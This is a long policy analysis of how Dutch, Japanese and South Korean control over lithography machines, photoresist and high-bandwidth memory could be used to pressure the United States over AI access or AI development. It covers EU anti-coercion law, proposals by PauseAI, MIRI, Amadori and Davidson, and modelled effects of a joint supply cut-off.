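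Some Dutch critics thought the response came too late. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said Europe should have protected the company better from American political interference, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026).

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it retaliate against economic pressure. The law defines coercion as a foreign government applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state take, change or abandon a particular decision. The measures must also interfere with a legitimate sovereign choice, so a foreign government's policy does not qualify merely because it harms Europe.

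The European Commission examines how severe the measure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the foreign government has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise. The table applies the definition to the three American actions. Its last column is an interpretation of the law, not an official finding.

| American action | What Washington wanted from Europe | Fit with the definition of coercion |
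|---|---|---|
| Tariff threat over Greenland | Denmark's agreement to sell territory | Strong |
| Order on Anthropic's models | No publicly known demand | Weak |
| MATCH Act, if Congress passes it | Tighter export controls on China | Fairly strong, though Washington could cite shared security concerns |

Boekestijn's legal objection is therefore sound for the June order but would be less persuasive when applied to the MATCH Act, which would demand a specific change in Dutch policy and penalize refusal. Even so, the Dutch government says it shares some of its partners' concerns about chip technology reaching China, which would help Washington argue that the bill had a legitimate purpose.

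The procedure involves several steps:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the member states to confirm the finding. They normally have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
3. The EU tries to persuade the foreign government to stop, through talks or mediation.
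4. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, on which a committee of member states votes. It should normally decide whether they are needed within six months of the finding of coercion.

The Netherlands could not start the process alone or veto it. If every step took the maximum time allowed, the EU would need about a year, though a determined Commission could act much faster. But the Greenland tariff threat lasted only days and the order on Anthropic's models less than three weeks, so the EU could hardly have responded to either before it ended. The MATCH Act would give allies about five months, and on the normal schedule the EU would still be deciding whether the bill was coercive when that deadline passed.

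The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, often called its trade "bazooka", is slow to use but could still deter an opponent if the countermeasures are severe enough. These can include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services and investment. The EU could therefore limit exports of ASML's machines, and perhaps maintenance too.

The response would also have to be proportionate to the harm Europe had suffered. If the MATCH Act cost ASML $9 billion in sales, a complete ban on selling ASML machines to the American chip industry could cost that industry far more. The Commission would find a limited tax or quota much easier to justify.

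Member states would have their own reasons to hesitate, since all of them would risk American retaliation, while the bill would mainly hurt the Netherlands and a few countries that supply ASML. They have nevertheless opposed the bill publicly. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally. This opposition still falls well short of majority support for restricting exports to the United States.

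### Whether Dutch export law allows retaliation

The Dutch government could refuse export licences much faster than the EU could complete its coercion procedure, but the law limits its reasons for doing so. Its licensing system follows the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Sjoerdsma says that under these rules export controls are not export bans, and that Dutch policy aims to prevent weapons proliferation and undesirable uses. Refusing a licence because the United States had passed an unwelcome trade law would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

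The regulation lets officials consider national foreign and security policy, so a government that sincerely believed a buyer's AI development was dangerous might have a stronger legal case than one seeking compensation for lost sales. The government would need evidence linking the machines to that danger, and ASML could challenge the decision in court. No Dutch government is known to have tried this against an ally.

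EU rules also make it harder for the Netherlands to withhold tools on its own. An EU-wide general licence allows companies to send most goods on the EU's control list to the United States without applying for each shipment, and the Netherlands cannot change the list of destinations itself. It could not impose the export tax that Macquarie suggested either, because only the EU can set customs duties.

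That general licence does not cover Taiwan, so Dutch officials have more direct control over machines for TSMC's factories there. The Anti-Coercion Instrument permits retaliation only against the country responsible for the coercion, which would leave most production of American AI processors untouched because it takes place in Taiwan. Dutch licensing can affect that production, but officials would have to justify refusing machines to a company that had done nothing to the Netherlands.

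## Proposals to use supply cuts to slow or stop AI development

Most Europeans who discussed withholding ASML's machines in 2026 wanted to protect Europe's trade or its access to American AI. A smaller group of campaigners and researchers wants to use the same supplies to restrain AI development. Most of them fear artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because they doubt its developers could control it. Their proposals differ in what they demand, whom they address and what would happen if the demand were refused. No government is known to have adopted any of them.

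### Conditions on ASML's customers

On 13 December 2025, about 25 people demonstrated in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence. The campaign group PauseAI, which organised the protest, wanted ASML to sell only to customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements, submit to checks by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers. PauseAI says medical research, climate modelling and other beneficial uses of AI could continue.

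The requirement to bind business customers is essential, because ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung, which are not trying to build superintelligence themselves. TSMC would have to impose the terms on Nvidia, Nvidia on the companies that buy its processors, and those companies on the AI developers that rent the processors. China's suspended rare-earth rules relied on a similar chain of declarations, which remains largely untested. A chipmaker that refused PauseAI's terms would get no new machines but could keep using the ones it had. PauseAI mentions that ASML can shut down its machines remotely, which would penalize a chipmaker much faster, but does not ask the company to do so.

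These customers also have no binding moratorium to join. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which seeks a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

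Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed different conditions in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* in 2026. According to van Gerven's *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (2026), their proposal would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. The main target was Terafab, a huge chip factory that Elon Musk is planning in Texas. Musk had appeared at an ASML technology summit over the objections of some employees, according to *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte* in Wynia's week.

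Refusing to supply Terafab would be easier than refusing TSMC, because it would not interrupt anyone's existing chip supply. But it would do little to slow AI soon, since Musk's companies could keep buying processors made elsewhere. Dutch officials would also have to decide what counts as democratic control of a private company, and the EU's general licence for exports to the United States would limit their power to refuse a buyer there.

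Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips*, considers the two writers' concerns justified but argues that only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI. Under a Dutch sales rule, developers could indeed still train models on the chips they already have. But his objection leaves open how to get an agreement if the AI leader does not want one, and some supporters of supply cuts see them as a way to get its government to negotiate.

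### A coalition with penalties that rise together

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Alex Amadori and co-authors. In an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), they were pessimistic about middle powers acting alone. They found that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by denying it supplies, but that the superpower would probably build its own supply chain in "a handful of years". China's long search for a substitute for EUV suggests that lithography could take longer. They call the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the superpower will win the race without a war or losing control of its AI, and will then respect its ally's sovereignty.

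Amadori and co-authors want middle powers to form a coalition by treaty. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and set a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. For the most dangerous research, members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty simultaneously, so that the target knew the consequences of crossing a line and could not treat the measure as one country's decision.

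A country could avoid the penalties by joining an inspection system designed to show that no member is building superintelligence. The coalition's designers borrow this system from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

MIRI's own plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is for a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

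Under this plan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would help enforce a halt that the AI leader had already accepted. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also proposes sanctions, asset restrictions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations. The United States and China would initially form the governing council, which could admit other states with particular leverage over AI development. The plan needs less coercion than Amadori's because it assumes that the two hardest governments to persuade have agreed.

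### How far the three suppliers are from the threshold

The coalition's treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Its designers think this threshold is high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough for middle powers to reach without a superpower among them. Until then, governments could show that they were willing to join without suffering heavy losses or provoking retaliation for measures too weak to work.

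The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are far below both thresholds. *Largest economies in the world* (2026) gives their GDPs for 2026 as $1.41 trillion, $4.46 trillion and $1.94 trillion, and Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts the world total at $123.6 trillion. Their combined share is therefore:

(1.41 + 4.46 + 1.94) ÷ 123.6 = 6.3%

The three countries would need partners with another $16.9 trillion of GDP, more than three times Germany's economy. The population gap is wider. They have about 192 million people, or 2.3% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion, and would need nearly 1.5 billion more. The table adds some possible partners, using rounded population figures.

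| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| The three suppliers and India | 10.0% | About 20% |
| The three suppliers, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada | 21.1% | About 6% |
| All nine countries | 24.7% | About 24% |

Rich US allies could meet the GDP threshold alone, but to meet the population threshold they would need India or many other populous countries. Without India, China or the United States, the coalition would have to recruit countries with about a third of the world's remaining population. The United States could therefore obstruct the coalition by offering India a better deal.

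Neither threshold measures control of the chip supply chain. Germany would add Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers, while India would mainly add people and a large market. In principle, a coalition could meet both thresholds without the Netherlands and so have no direct control over ASML. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could start withholding goods under their own licensing laws without waiting for other countries to join. A larger coalition would help them withstand retaliation, partly by providing other markets for the cars and machinery that the United States might stop buying.

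### Supplies in exchange for access to AI

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes using the same supplies mainly to keep American AI available to allies. He assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, leaving other countries far behind economically and militarily. Davidson wants middle powers to help the United States compete with China and to insist in return that their companies get the best models on the same commercial terms as American ones, and that their armed forces get comparable access.

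Most of the suggested methods are friendly. Allies could host data centers, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. But Davidson thinks they also need an alternative if Washington refuses, and China is the only other country with comparable AI to offer. Davidson therefore argues that allies should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States, but admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

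Washington already has ways to keep ASML's advanced machines and Korean HBM out of China, which weakens any threat to sell them there instead. Japan has more freedom with photoresist, but its companies already sell much of it to China, so an offer to sell would give Beijing little that it lacks. Withholding goods from the United States would still hurt American companies, but it would be harder to add pressure by helping China, their main rival.

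Later in Davidson's plan, middle powers would demand a pause if the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance. Davidson thinks Washington might refuse, because stopping would be a big sacrifice for a government that saw little risk of losing control of its AI. Because a pause would only postpone superintelligence, Davidson argues that middle powers should also demand that the United States design it to refuse to help crush them.

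A revised version of *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* suggests limiting that commitment to two years, because it might otherwise mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI system. The two years are meant to cover a period when AI systems rapidly improve their own software on existing chips. Withholding new chips would have little effect during that period but could matter more afterwards, when further progress would require more hardware.

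| Proposal | Demand | Addressed to | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Join a binding moratorium and accept inspections | ASML's customers and, through them, AI developers | No new ASML machines |
| Maheshwari and Barten | Develop AI safely, peacefully and under democratic control | Buyers of ASML's most advanced machines, especially Terafab | No advanced machines |
| Amadori and co-authors | Stay below agreed red lines and join an inspection system | Every country, including both superpowers | Export controls, rising to economic isolation and possibly force |
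| Scher and colleagues | Stop training above a set size and restrict research | First the United States and China, then everyone else | For outsiders, no chips or chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and possibly force |
| Davidson | Share the best AI with allies; later, pause | The United States | Allies supply China instead |

### Why access is easier to grant and to check

American AI companies want foreign customers, so Washington would sacrifice little in normal times by guaranteeing allies access. It would lose the option of cutting them off in a crisis and would have to accept some extra risk of theft or misuse. Stopping development would be a far larger concession, because the United States would give up most of the future profits and military advantages it expects from its lead. A smaller expected loss from supply cuts could therefore be enough to persuade Washington to guarantee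 access.

Washington could also grant access without waiting for Beijing. But it would be unlikely to stop AI development unless China stopped too, and Dutch or Korean officials could not promise that for China.

Officials in The Hague or Seoul can check access fairly easily by using the model and comparing its performance with what American customers get. Europeans noticed at once when Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026. Some violations would be harder to detect, such as a company keeping a stronger model for itself or for the American military. But if ordinary access ended, allies could suspend deliveries until it returned.

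A halt to AI development would be difficult to verify. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments would have to find existing chips, including any smuggled abroad or hidden in secret military sites, and move them into monitored data centers. Inspectors would then need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. If nobody trusted the monitoring, the last resort would be to disconnect the chips and have inspectors from rival states confirm it, but disconnecting them would also end legitimate uses of AI.

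Limits on the size of training runs would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If r is that factor, the time it takes for the requirement to fall to a tenth is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

A model that now requires 10²⁵ calculations would require only 10²⁴, the proposed limit, in about seven months at the fastest estimated rate and about two years at the slowest. The inspectors would therefore also have to monitor research, perhaps by interviewing scientists. That would work less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

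Under a late agreement, one government could also never prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because the files for even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a few can run it once it is trained.

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. Dutch, Japanese and Korean officials can learn from licence applications where machines, resist and memory are going, but not what an American company does with its finished processors. They could therefore check a limit on new chip production much better than a complete stop to AI development, but such a limit would leave all the chips already installed in use.

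### Pressure on one member at a time

A reader of the coalition proposal objected that the United States could threaten or reward members individually until some left. Washington already bargains this way over tariffs, and it could offer lower duties or a firmer defence commitment to the first country to leave. Agreeing to impose penalties together does not prevent this, because Washington still decides which members to retaliate against.

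Amadori called this a good point that the first version of the proposal had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties would discourage members from leaving, but they would also make governments warier of joining, especially those that depend on American protection. If one member left, the cut-off might still hold, since Korean memory would not replace Japanese resist, but the remaining members would face retaliation with fewer partners.

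Amadori's main answer is that the coalition needs leaders deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to destroy its country, or to leave it permanently under American control, would not give up in exchange for a better tariff rate. That is plausible, but few middle powers seem close to that view. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht notes how little they reacted when the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers that would determine how many advanced chips they could import. Leicht thinks countries that fall behind might eventually try to slow AI by restricting ASML's exports, and calls this a "desperation move" that might not serve Dutch or European economic interests. A government that waited until it was desperate would probably have less leverage.

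### A leader close to its goal

The same reader also doubted that economic pressure would work if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, since they might accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The coalition's designers also concede that even complete economic isolation might not be enough at that stage. The economic damage from a cut-off is limited, and a government might see almost no limit to the value of winning.

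Amadori replied that this is why the plan includes a right of self-defence, and expects the coalition would have to use at least some of its penalties. Economic measures could slow a superpower's programme while middle powers prepared to deter it militarily. If the cut-off serves mainly to delay the programme, the hardest part of the plan becomes the threat of force, where most middle powers are even weaker relative to the United States than they are in trade.

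MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more doubtful about deterrence. It argues that some powerful people will want superintelligence whatever the risk, so concerned countries would have to make it impossible to build, not just expensive. Supply controls help with this even if the target state never yields, because they limit how many chips it can add. They help most early on, before AI systems running on already installed chips can do research that leads to rapid progress.

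*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* questions whether leaders would be so determined to continue. It uses game theory to test the common assumption that a halt goes against a state's interests, and argues that self-interest could favour a moratorium. If American leaders came to believe that winning the race might also destroy their country, they would have much less to lose by stopping, and a modest supply threat might be enough to make them stop. Convincing them of the danger could then matter more than increasing the economic pressure.

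### Gains to a rival

The United States would also ask whether China would benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Critics of a moratorium at the American Enterprise Institute point out that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

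Cutting off new chips would be less drastic than a pause, because American companies would keep the world's largest stock of processors, which China could not quickly match. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would need about 26 years at its 2026 production rate to make as much computing power as Nvidia makes in 2026. But Huawei's output is growing, and Chinese developers can progress through better software. The United States would still lose more from a cut-off that applied equally to both countries, because China is already cut off from EUV lithography machines and most foreign high-bandwidth memory.

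MIRI proposes denying chips and chipmaking equipment to every country outside its proposed agreement, banning imports of those countries' AI services, and offering members shared computing power for approved uses. The plan is most convincing if both the United States and China join. If only the United States joined, China would still have its own chipmakers and a strong reason to expand them.

Amadori and co-authors hope that rivalry between the superpowers would help the coalition. Once the coalition was large enough, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and neither would want to be the last one outside. For this to work, each would have to believe that inspectors could catch the other cheating. Otherwise China might join to cut off American chip supplies while continuing its own research in secret, and the United States would have good reason to stay out.

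Davidson's plan uses the rivalry in the opposite way, by threatening to strengthen China. One reader of the first draft feared that encouraging middle powers to play both sides would lead to chaos. Another argued that middle powers should instead fight for a long ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, for their own good and the world's. Davidson acknowledges that stronger middle powers could make war and reckless competition more likely, but thinks they could also press both superpowers to slow down. A government that had just offered China advanced chipmaking tools would find it hard to persuade Washington to do so.

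## A joint cut-off worked through step by step

Suppose the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments jointly ask the United States to limit its AI development and admit inspectors. Washington refuses, and the three governments stop all supplies meant for American AI on the same day. No group of governments has tried this, so the account below combines published figures on stocks, servicing and chip sales with inferences about how companies and officials would react.

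### Two routes through Taiwan

Few of the withheld goods would have gone directly to the United States. Lawfare notes that virtually all leading AI chips come from Taiwan, and most of the machines, photoresist and memory used to make them go to factories there or in South Korea. Japan and the Netherlands could keep supplying South Korean factories as long as Seoul withheld the finished memory. Supplies to Taiwan are harder to handle because its government is not part of the plan. The three countries could cut off its factories, or keep supplying them on condition that the chips do not go to American AI companies.

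Cutting off the factories' supplies requires no cooperation from Taiwan. Tokyo would stop licensing resist exports, The Hague would withhold machines, parts and engineers, and Seoul would withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But the same factories make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment worldwide, including in the three supplier countries. Taiwan would suffer most, although it has no control over American AI policy. It might also become less safe. Lawfare describes the theory of a "silicon shield", which holds that China is less likely to attack Taiwan because an attack would disrupt the world's chip supply. Idle factories would offer little such protection. Taiwan relies on American weapons and support, so its government would probably take Washington's side.

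Conditions would do less damage but require much more of Taiwan. In 2019, Japan required South Korean buyers to certify that they would not put its chemicals to military use. Under a similar rule, TSMC would have to certify that no wafer made with Japanese resist would become a processor for an American AI company. It would then have to turn away Nvidia and other major customers. Taiwan's government would have to let TSMC comply and let foreign officials check orders across an industry that, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, includes more than 300 companies. Washington could forbid TSMC to sign and back that order by threatening its access to the American tools its factories use.

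The conditions would also have to cover who owns and uses the chips, not just where they go. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and they can use a data center in Malaysia or Norway almost as easily as one in Ohio. Smugglers can also evade such rules on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that they moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Nvidia had a legal duty to prevent those sales, but under a joint cut-off, both Nvidia and the American government would want the chips to reach American customers.

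Restricting HBM would avoid much of this difficulty. Nearly all of it goes into AI processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung know which customer each batch is for. Seoul could therefore refuse to license stacks for Nvidia, Google and other American designers while TSMC kept making phone chips. Taiwan would only have to avoid diverting memory meant for other customers. The drawback is that Nvidia also sells to companies in the supplier countries. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

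### How long the stocks would last

Major chipmakers hold enough photoresist for between several weeks and a few months, and with some American resist also available, they might sustain output for around six months, according to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage* (2026). That estimate dates from April 2026, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had reduced supplies of naphtha, an oil product used to make resist solvents. It is probably too high for a joint cut-off, because it was made for a shortage rather than a complete stop.

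Chipmakers could not stretch this much further by buying ahead, because resist spoils. TrendForce cites a shelf life of three to six months for high-end resists, while a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times gives six to 12 months for resists in general. Asian chipmakers have been adding to their material stocks since late 2025, according to DigiTimes.

Samsung and SK Hynix typically need about a year to approve a resist when a supplier changes only its raw materials, and more for their most advanced processes, so a substitute would take longer. The American toolmaker Lam Research has developed a resist that is applied as a dry film, which might eventually reduce the need for Japanese liquid resists. But Lam is working on it with Japan's JSR, and the metal-oxide resists involved have struggled to gain adoption in EUV, according to marklapedus in *The Latest News In Lithography*.

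Japan would also have to cut off resist that its companies make in Taiwan. JSR is building its first resist plant there, years after its two main rivals built theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. Japanese export licences do not cover resist that never leaves Taiwan, so Tokyo would have to block any ingredients the plants import from Japan or press the parent companies.

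A halt in HBM supplies would probably reduce output sooner, because packaging plants add memory near the end of production. Memory can be stored longer than resist, so American companies could stockpile it if they had warning, but there is little to buy in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies HBM and packaging, rather than processor chips, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Ordinary memory is scarce too. According to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*, TSMC was holding $1 billion worth of finished iPhone chips before the launch of the iPhone 18 because Apple's assemblers could not get enough memory.

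The main remaining source would be Micron, which has 18% of HBM revenue. If Micron sold all its HBM to American AI companies, they could at first make roughly a fifth as many processors as before. Japan could reduce Micron's output too, because Micron has a memory plant there and, like its rivals, uses Japanese resist.

### How long the machines would run

Withholding new EUV machines would have little effect in the first year. ASML can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, plans to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and is looking into a further 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). It has already made about 340, so losing all of 2027's deliveries would leave the world's chipmakers with roughly a fifth fewer machines than they expected. The loss would affect them later still, because a new machine takes months to install and test.

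The queue for machines could make the threat more worrying, because a chipmaker that lost its place might wait years for another, even after the dispute had ended. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that demand is likely to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, and that customers are trying to secure orders as far ahead as 2030. The queue would also protect ASML if the Dutch refused only a few buyers, such as new factories in the United States, because other customers would take those machines, but not if the Dutch refused TSMC, the largest EUV customer. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, puts the company's third-quarter sales at €11.7 billion and its profit at €5 billion, so a long refusal would cost a great deal.

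Stopping parts and repairs would reduce output much faster. EUV machines need many technicians and would stop working without them, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. Dylan notes that ASML's engineers work beside the machines, and that some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, require skills learned only by experience. The laser maker TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to do more than 95% of the service work on TRUMPF equipment and can deliver spare parts to ASML every day of the year.

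Immersion machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, and EUV machines are more delicate. The first failures would therefore probably come within weeks and serious losses of output within a few months, though the timing is uncertain. TSMC would slow the decline by using its own technicians and taking parts from idle machines. It could also try to hire ASML's local engineers. The Dutch government would need ASML's help to prevent that, since the company says it has around 10,000 customer-support staff worldwide.

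ASML could reportedly act faster by shutting down EUV machines remotely. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company assured Dutch officials it could do this through the channel it uses for servicing and updates, after American officials asked what would happen to the machines if China attacked. Using the shut-off instead to pressure the United States would cut off chips to every customer at once, and Dutch export law does not clearly give ministers power over a machine that TSMC already owns. Even an explicit threat would give chipmakers a reason to disconnect their machines from ASML's network.

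The last column of the table is partly inference, especially for HBM and servicing.

| Withheld supply | What protects the buyer | When chip output would fall |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Stacks already delivered; Micron's output | Probably within weeks |
| Photoresist | Weeks to months of stock; some American resist | Between a few weeks and about six months |
| Parts and engineers | Stored parts; chipmakers' own technicians | Gradually, over weeks to months |
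| New EUV machines | Hundreds of existing machines | Hardly at all in the first year |
| Remote shut-off of EUV machines | Nothing, unless the buyer disconnects first | At once |

A cut-off of photoresist would affect data centers later than factories. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in production, and the finished processor still has to go into a server. Deliveries to data centers might therefore take most of a year to stop completely.

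### What a twelve-month halt in new chips would cost

The next calculation starts from the day when new chips stop arriving. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to late 2026. This fits two of its other estimates. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the amount that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If American capacity grows at the same rate as the world's and no chips wear out, then without a halt:

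installed compute after t years = installed compute today × 2.6ᵗ

With a halt, it stays where it is. The table sets today's installed compute at 100.

| Months since new chips stopped | Without a halt | With a halt | Share of expected compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | 127 | 100 | 79% |
| 6 | 161 | 100 | 62% |
| 9 | 205 | 100 | 49% |
| 12 | 260 | 100 | 38% |

After a year, the United States would have lost 160 units of growth and kept all 100 units it started with. Its companies could still run every existing model and train new ones, but they would have only 38% of the computing power they had planned for. Many would already have made commitments to customers and lenders based on that plan.

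Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Growth by a factor of 2.6 would bring it to about 39 million a year later. If 72% of that is in the United States, which is its share of the computing power sold since 2022, American capacity would be about 28 million. A twelve-month halt would then prevent about 45 million H100 equivalents of American growth.

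The effects would last beyond the halt. Withholding ASML's machines adds little to the initial shock but could slow the recovery. Pilz and colleagues found that the growth of leading AI supercomputers came about equally from using more chips and using better ones, with each factor growing 1.6-fold a year. Designers could keep improving their chips during the halt. If chipmakers also kept expanding their factories, production could return to its original path, and after another year the United States would have 516 units instead of 676, or 76% of the planned total. If the cut-off also set back the number of chips they could make by a year, the United States would have only about 356 units, or 53%.

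Total computing power also understates how much capacity to run AI agents American companies would lose. Newer processors have much faster memory and better connections between chips, so Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, a year-long halt would leave the United States with about 22% of the capacity it had expected. Demand for AI output was already growing much faster than supply in May, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so customers would soon face higher prices or rationing.

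The leading AI developers might suffer less than these averages suggest. They don't yet use most of the world's AI chips, so they could rent or buy capacity from others. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and the company could in principle repeat that during a halt by quadrupling its share of a fixed total. OpenAI and Anthropic could not both do this for long. But if the cut-off is meant to slow the most advanced research, the American government could defeat it for a while by giving these companies priority.

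Better software would also make up for some of the missing chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, equivalent to 1.6 to 5.9 doublings of hardware. The chips themselves add about 1.4 doublings a year. A halt would therefore remove nearly half of the annual growth in effective training capacity under the slow estimate, and only about a fifth under the fast one. The true loss is probably larger, because researchers need chips to test new software ideas.

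### Why one supplier could be enough

A finished AI processor needs a printed chip and memory, and no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. Production therefore depends on whichever input is scarcest:

processors made = the smallest of the numbers that lithography, photoresist and memory each allow

Suppose the supply of each input is normally enough for 100 processors. If Seoul's refusal cuts the memory supply to enough for 18, only 18 can be made. If Tokyo then halves the resist supply, the total is still 18, because the remaining resist is enough for 50. Tokyo's decision would reduce output only if Micron and other memory makers raised the memory supply above that level. A second country's refusal is useful mainly as insurance against substitutes, smuggling or a partner changing its mind.

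Each government has a reason to let another go first. Suppose that all three would gain 10 units from an American limit on AI, that any one cut-off would secure it, and that each country that acted would suffer 5 units of retaliation. A sole supplier would act, because 10 is more than 5. With several suppliers, each would rather gain the 10 units while another suffers the retaliation. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

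If the governments cannot coordinate, each is indifferent between acting and waiting only when it sees a 50% chance that another will act, because acting gains it 5 and waiting gains it 10 only if another does act. With two suppliers, each therefore has a 50% chance of acting, and the chance that neither acts is 25%. With three, each has about a 29% chance of acting, and the chance that none acts rises to 35%. These numbers are invented, but in general, adding countries that could impose the cut-off can make it less likely that any of them will.

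A country that withheld supplies alone could easily lose more from retaliation than it gained. If retaliation caused a loss of 15 units, none of the three would act alone, but all might act together if they could share the loss. For example, the governments could agree that only South Korea would withhold supplies, while Japan and the Netherlands compensated Korean exporters. But money would not replace American military protection, and Washington would decide which countries to retaliate against.

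The different delays make it even harder to divide the risk equally. In the first few months, the United States would feel the loss of Korean memory and perhaps of Japanese resist, but would hardly notice the missing Dutch machines, so Washington would have most reason to punish Seoul. The Dutch government could take on a fairer share of the risk by withdrawing ASML's engineers from Taiwan at the start, though that would also do much more harm to everyone else who buys chips there.

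Japan and the Netherlands would have some power to hold South Korea to the agreement, because SK Hynix and Samsung need Japanese photoresist and Dutch lithography machines. South Korea would have less power over them, which might discourage it from joining.

### How the United States could retaliate

Brookings thinks Washington might react even to a much milder scheme, in which middle powers pooled their efforts to build industrial AI. It lists possible responses, including licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter terms for cloud services, tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, and using security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. A joint cut-off would give Washington reason to go further. Brookings argues against using lithography, materials and memory to apply pressure at all, because that would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid.

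| American response | What it would hit | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | ASML's American light sources; American tools and parts in Korean factories | Prolongs the shortage of chips |
| Tariffs | Cars, machinery and other exports | Raises American prices |
| Refusal of chips and models | AI projects, cloud users and armed forces | Costs American companies foreign customers |
| Financial sanctions | Banks and companies that need dollars | Harms American investors and trust in the dollar |
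| Reduced military protection | All three countries' security | Weakens the American position against China and Russia |

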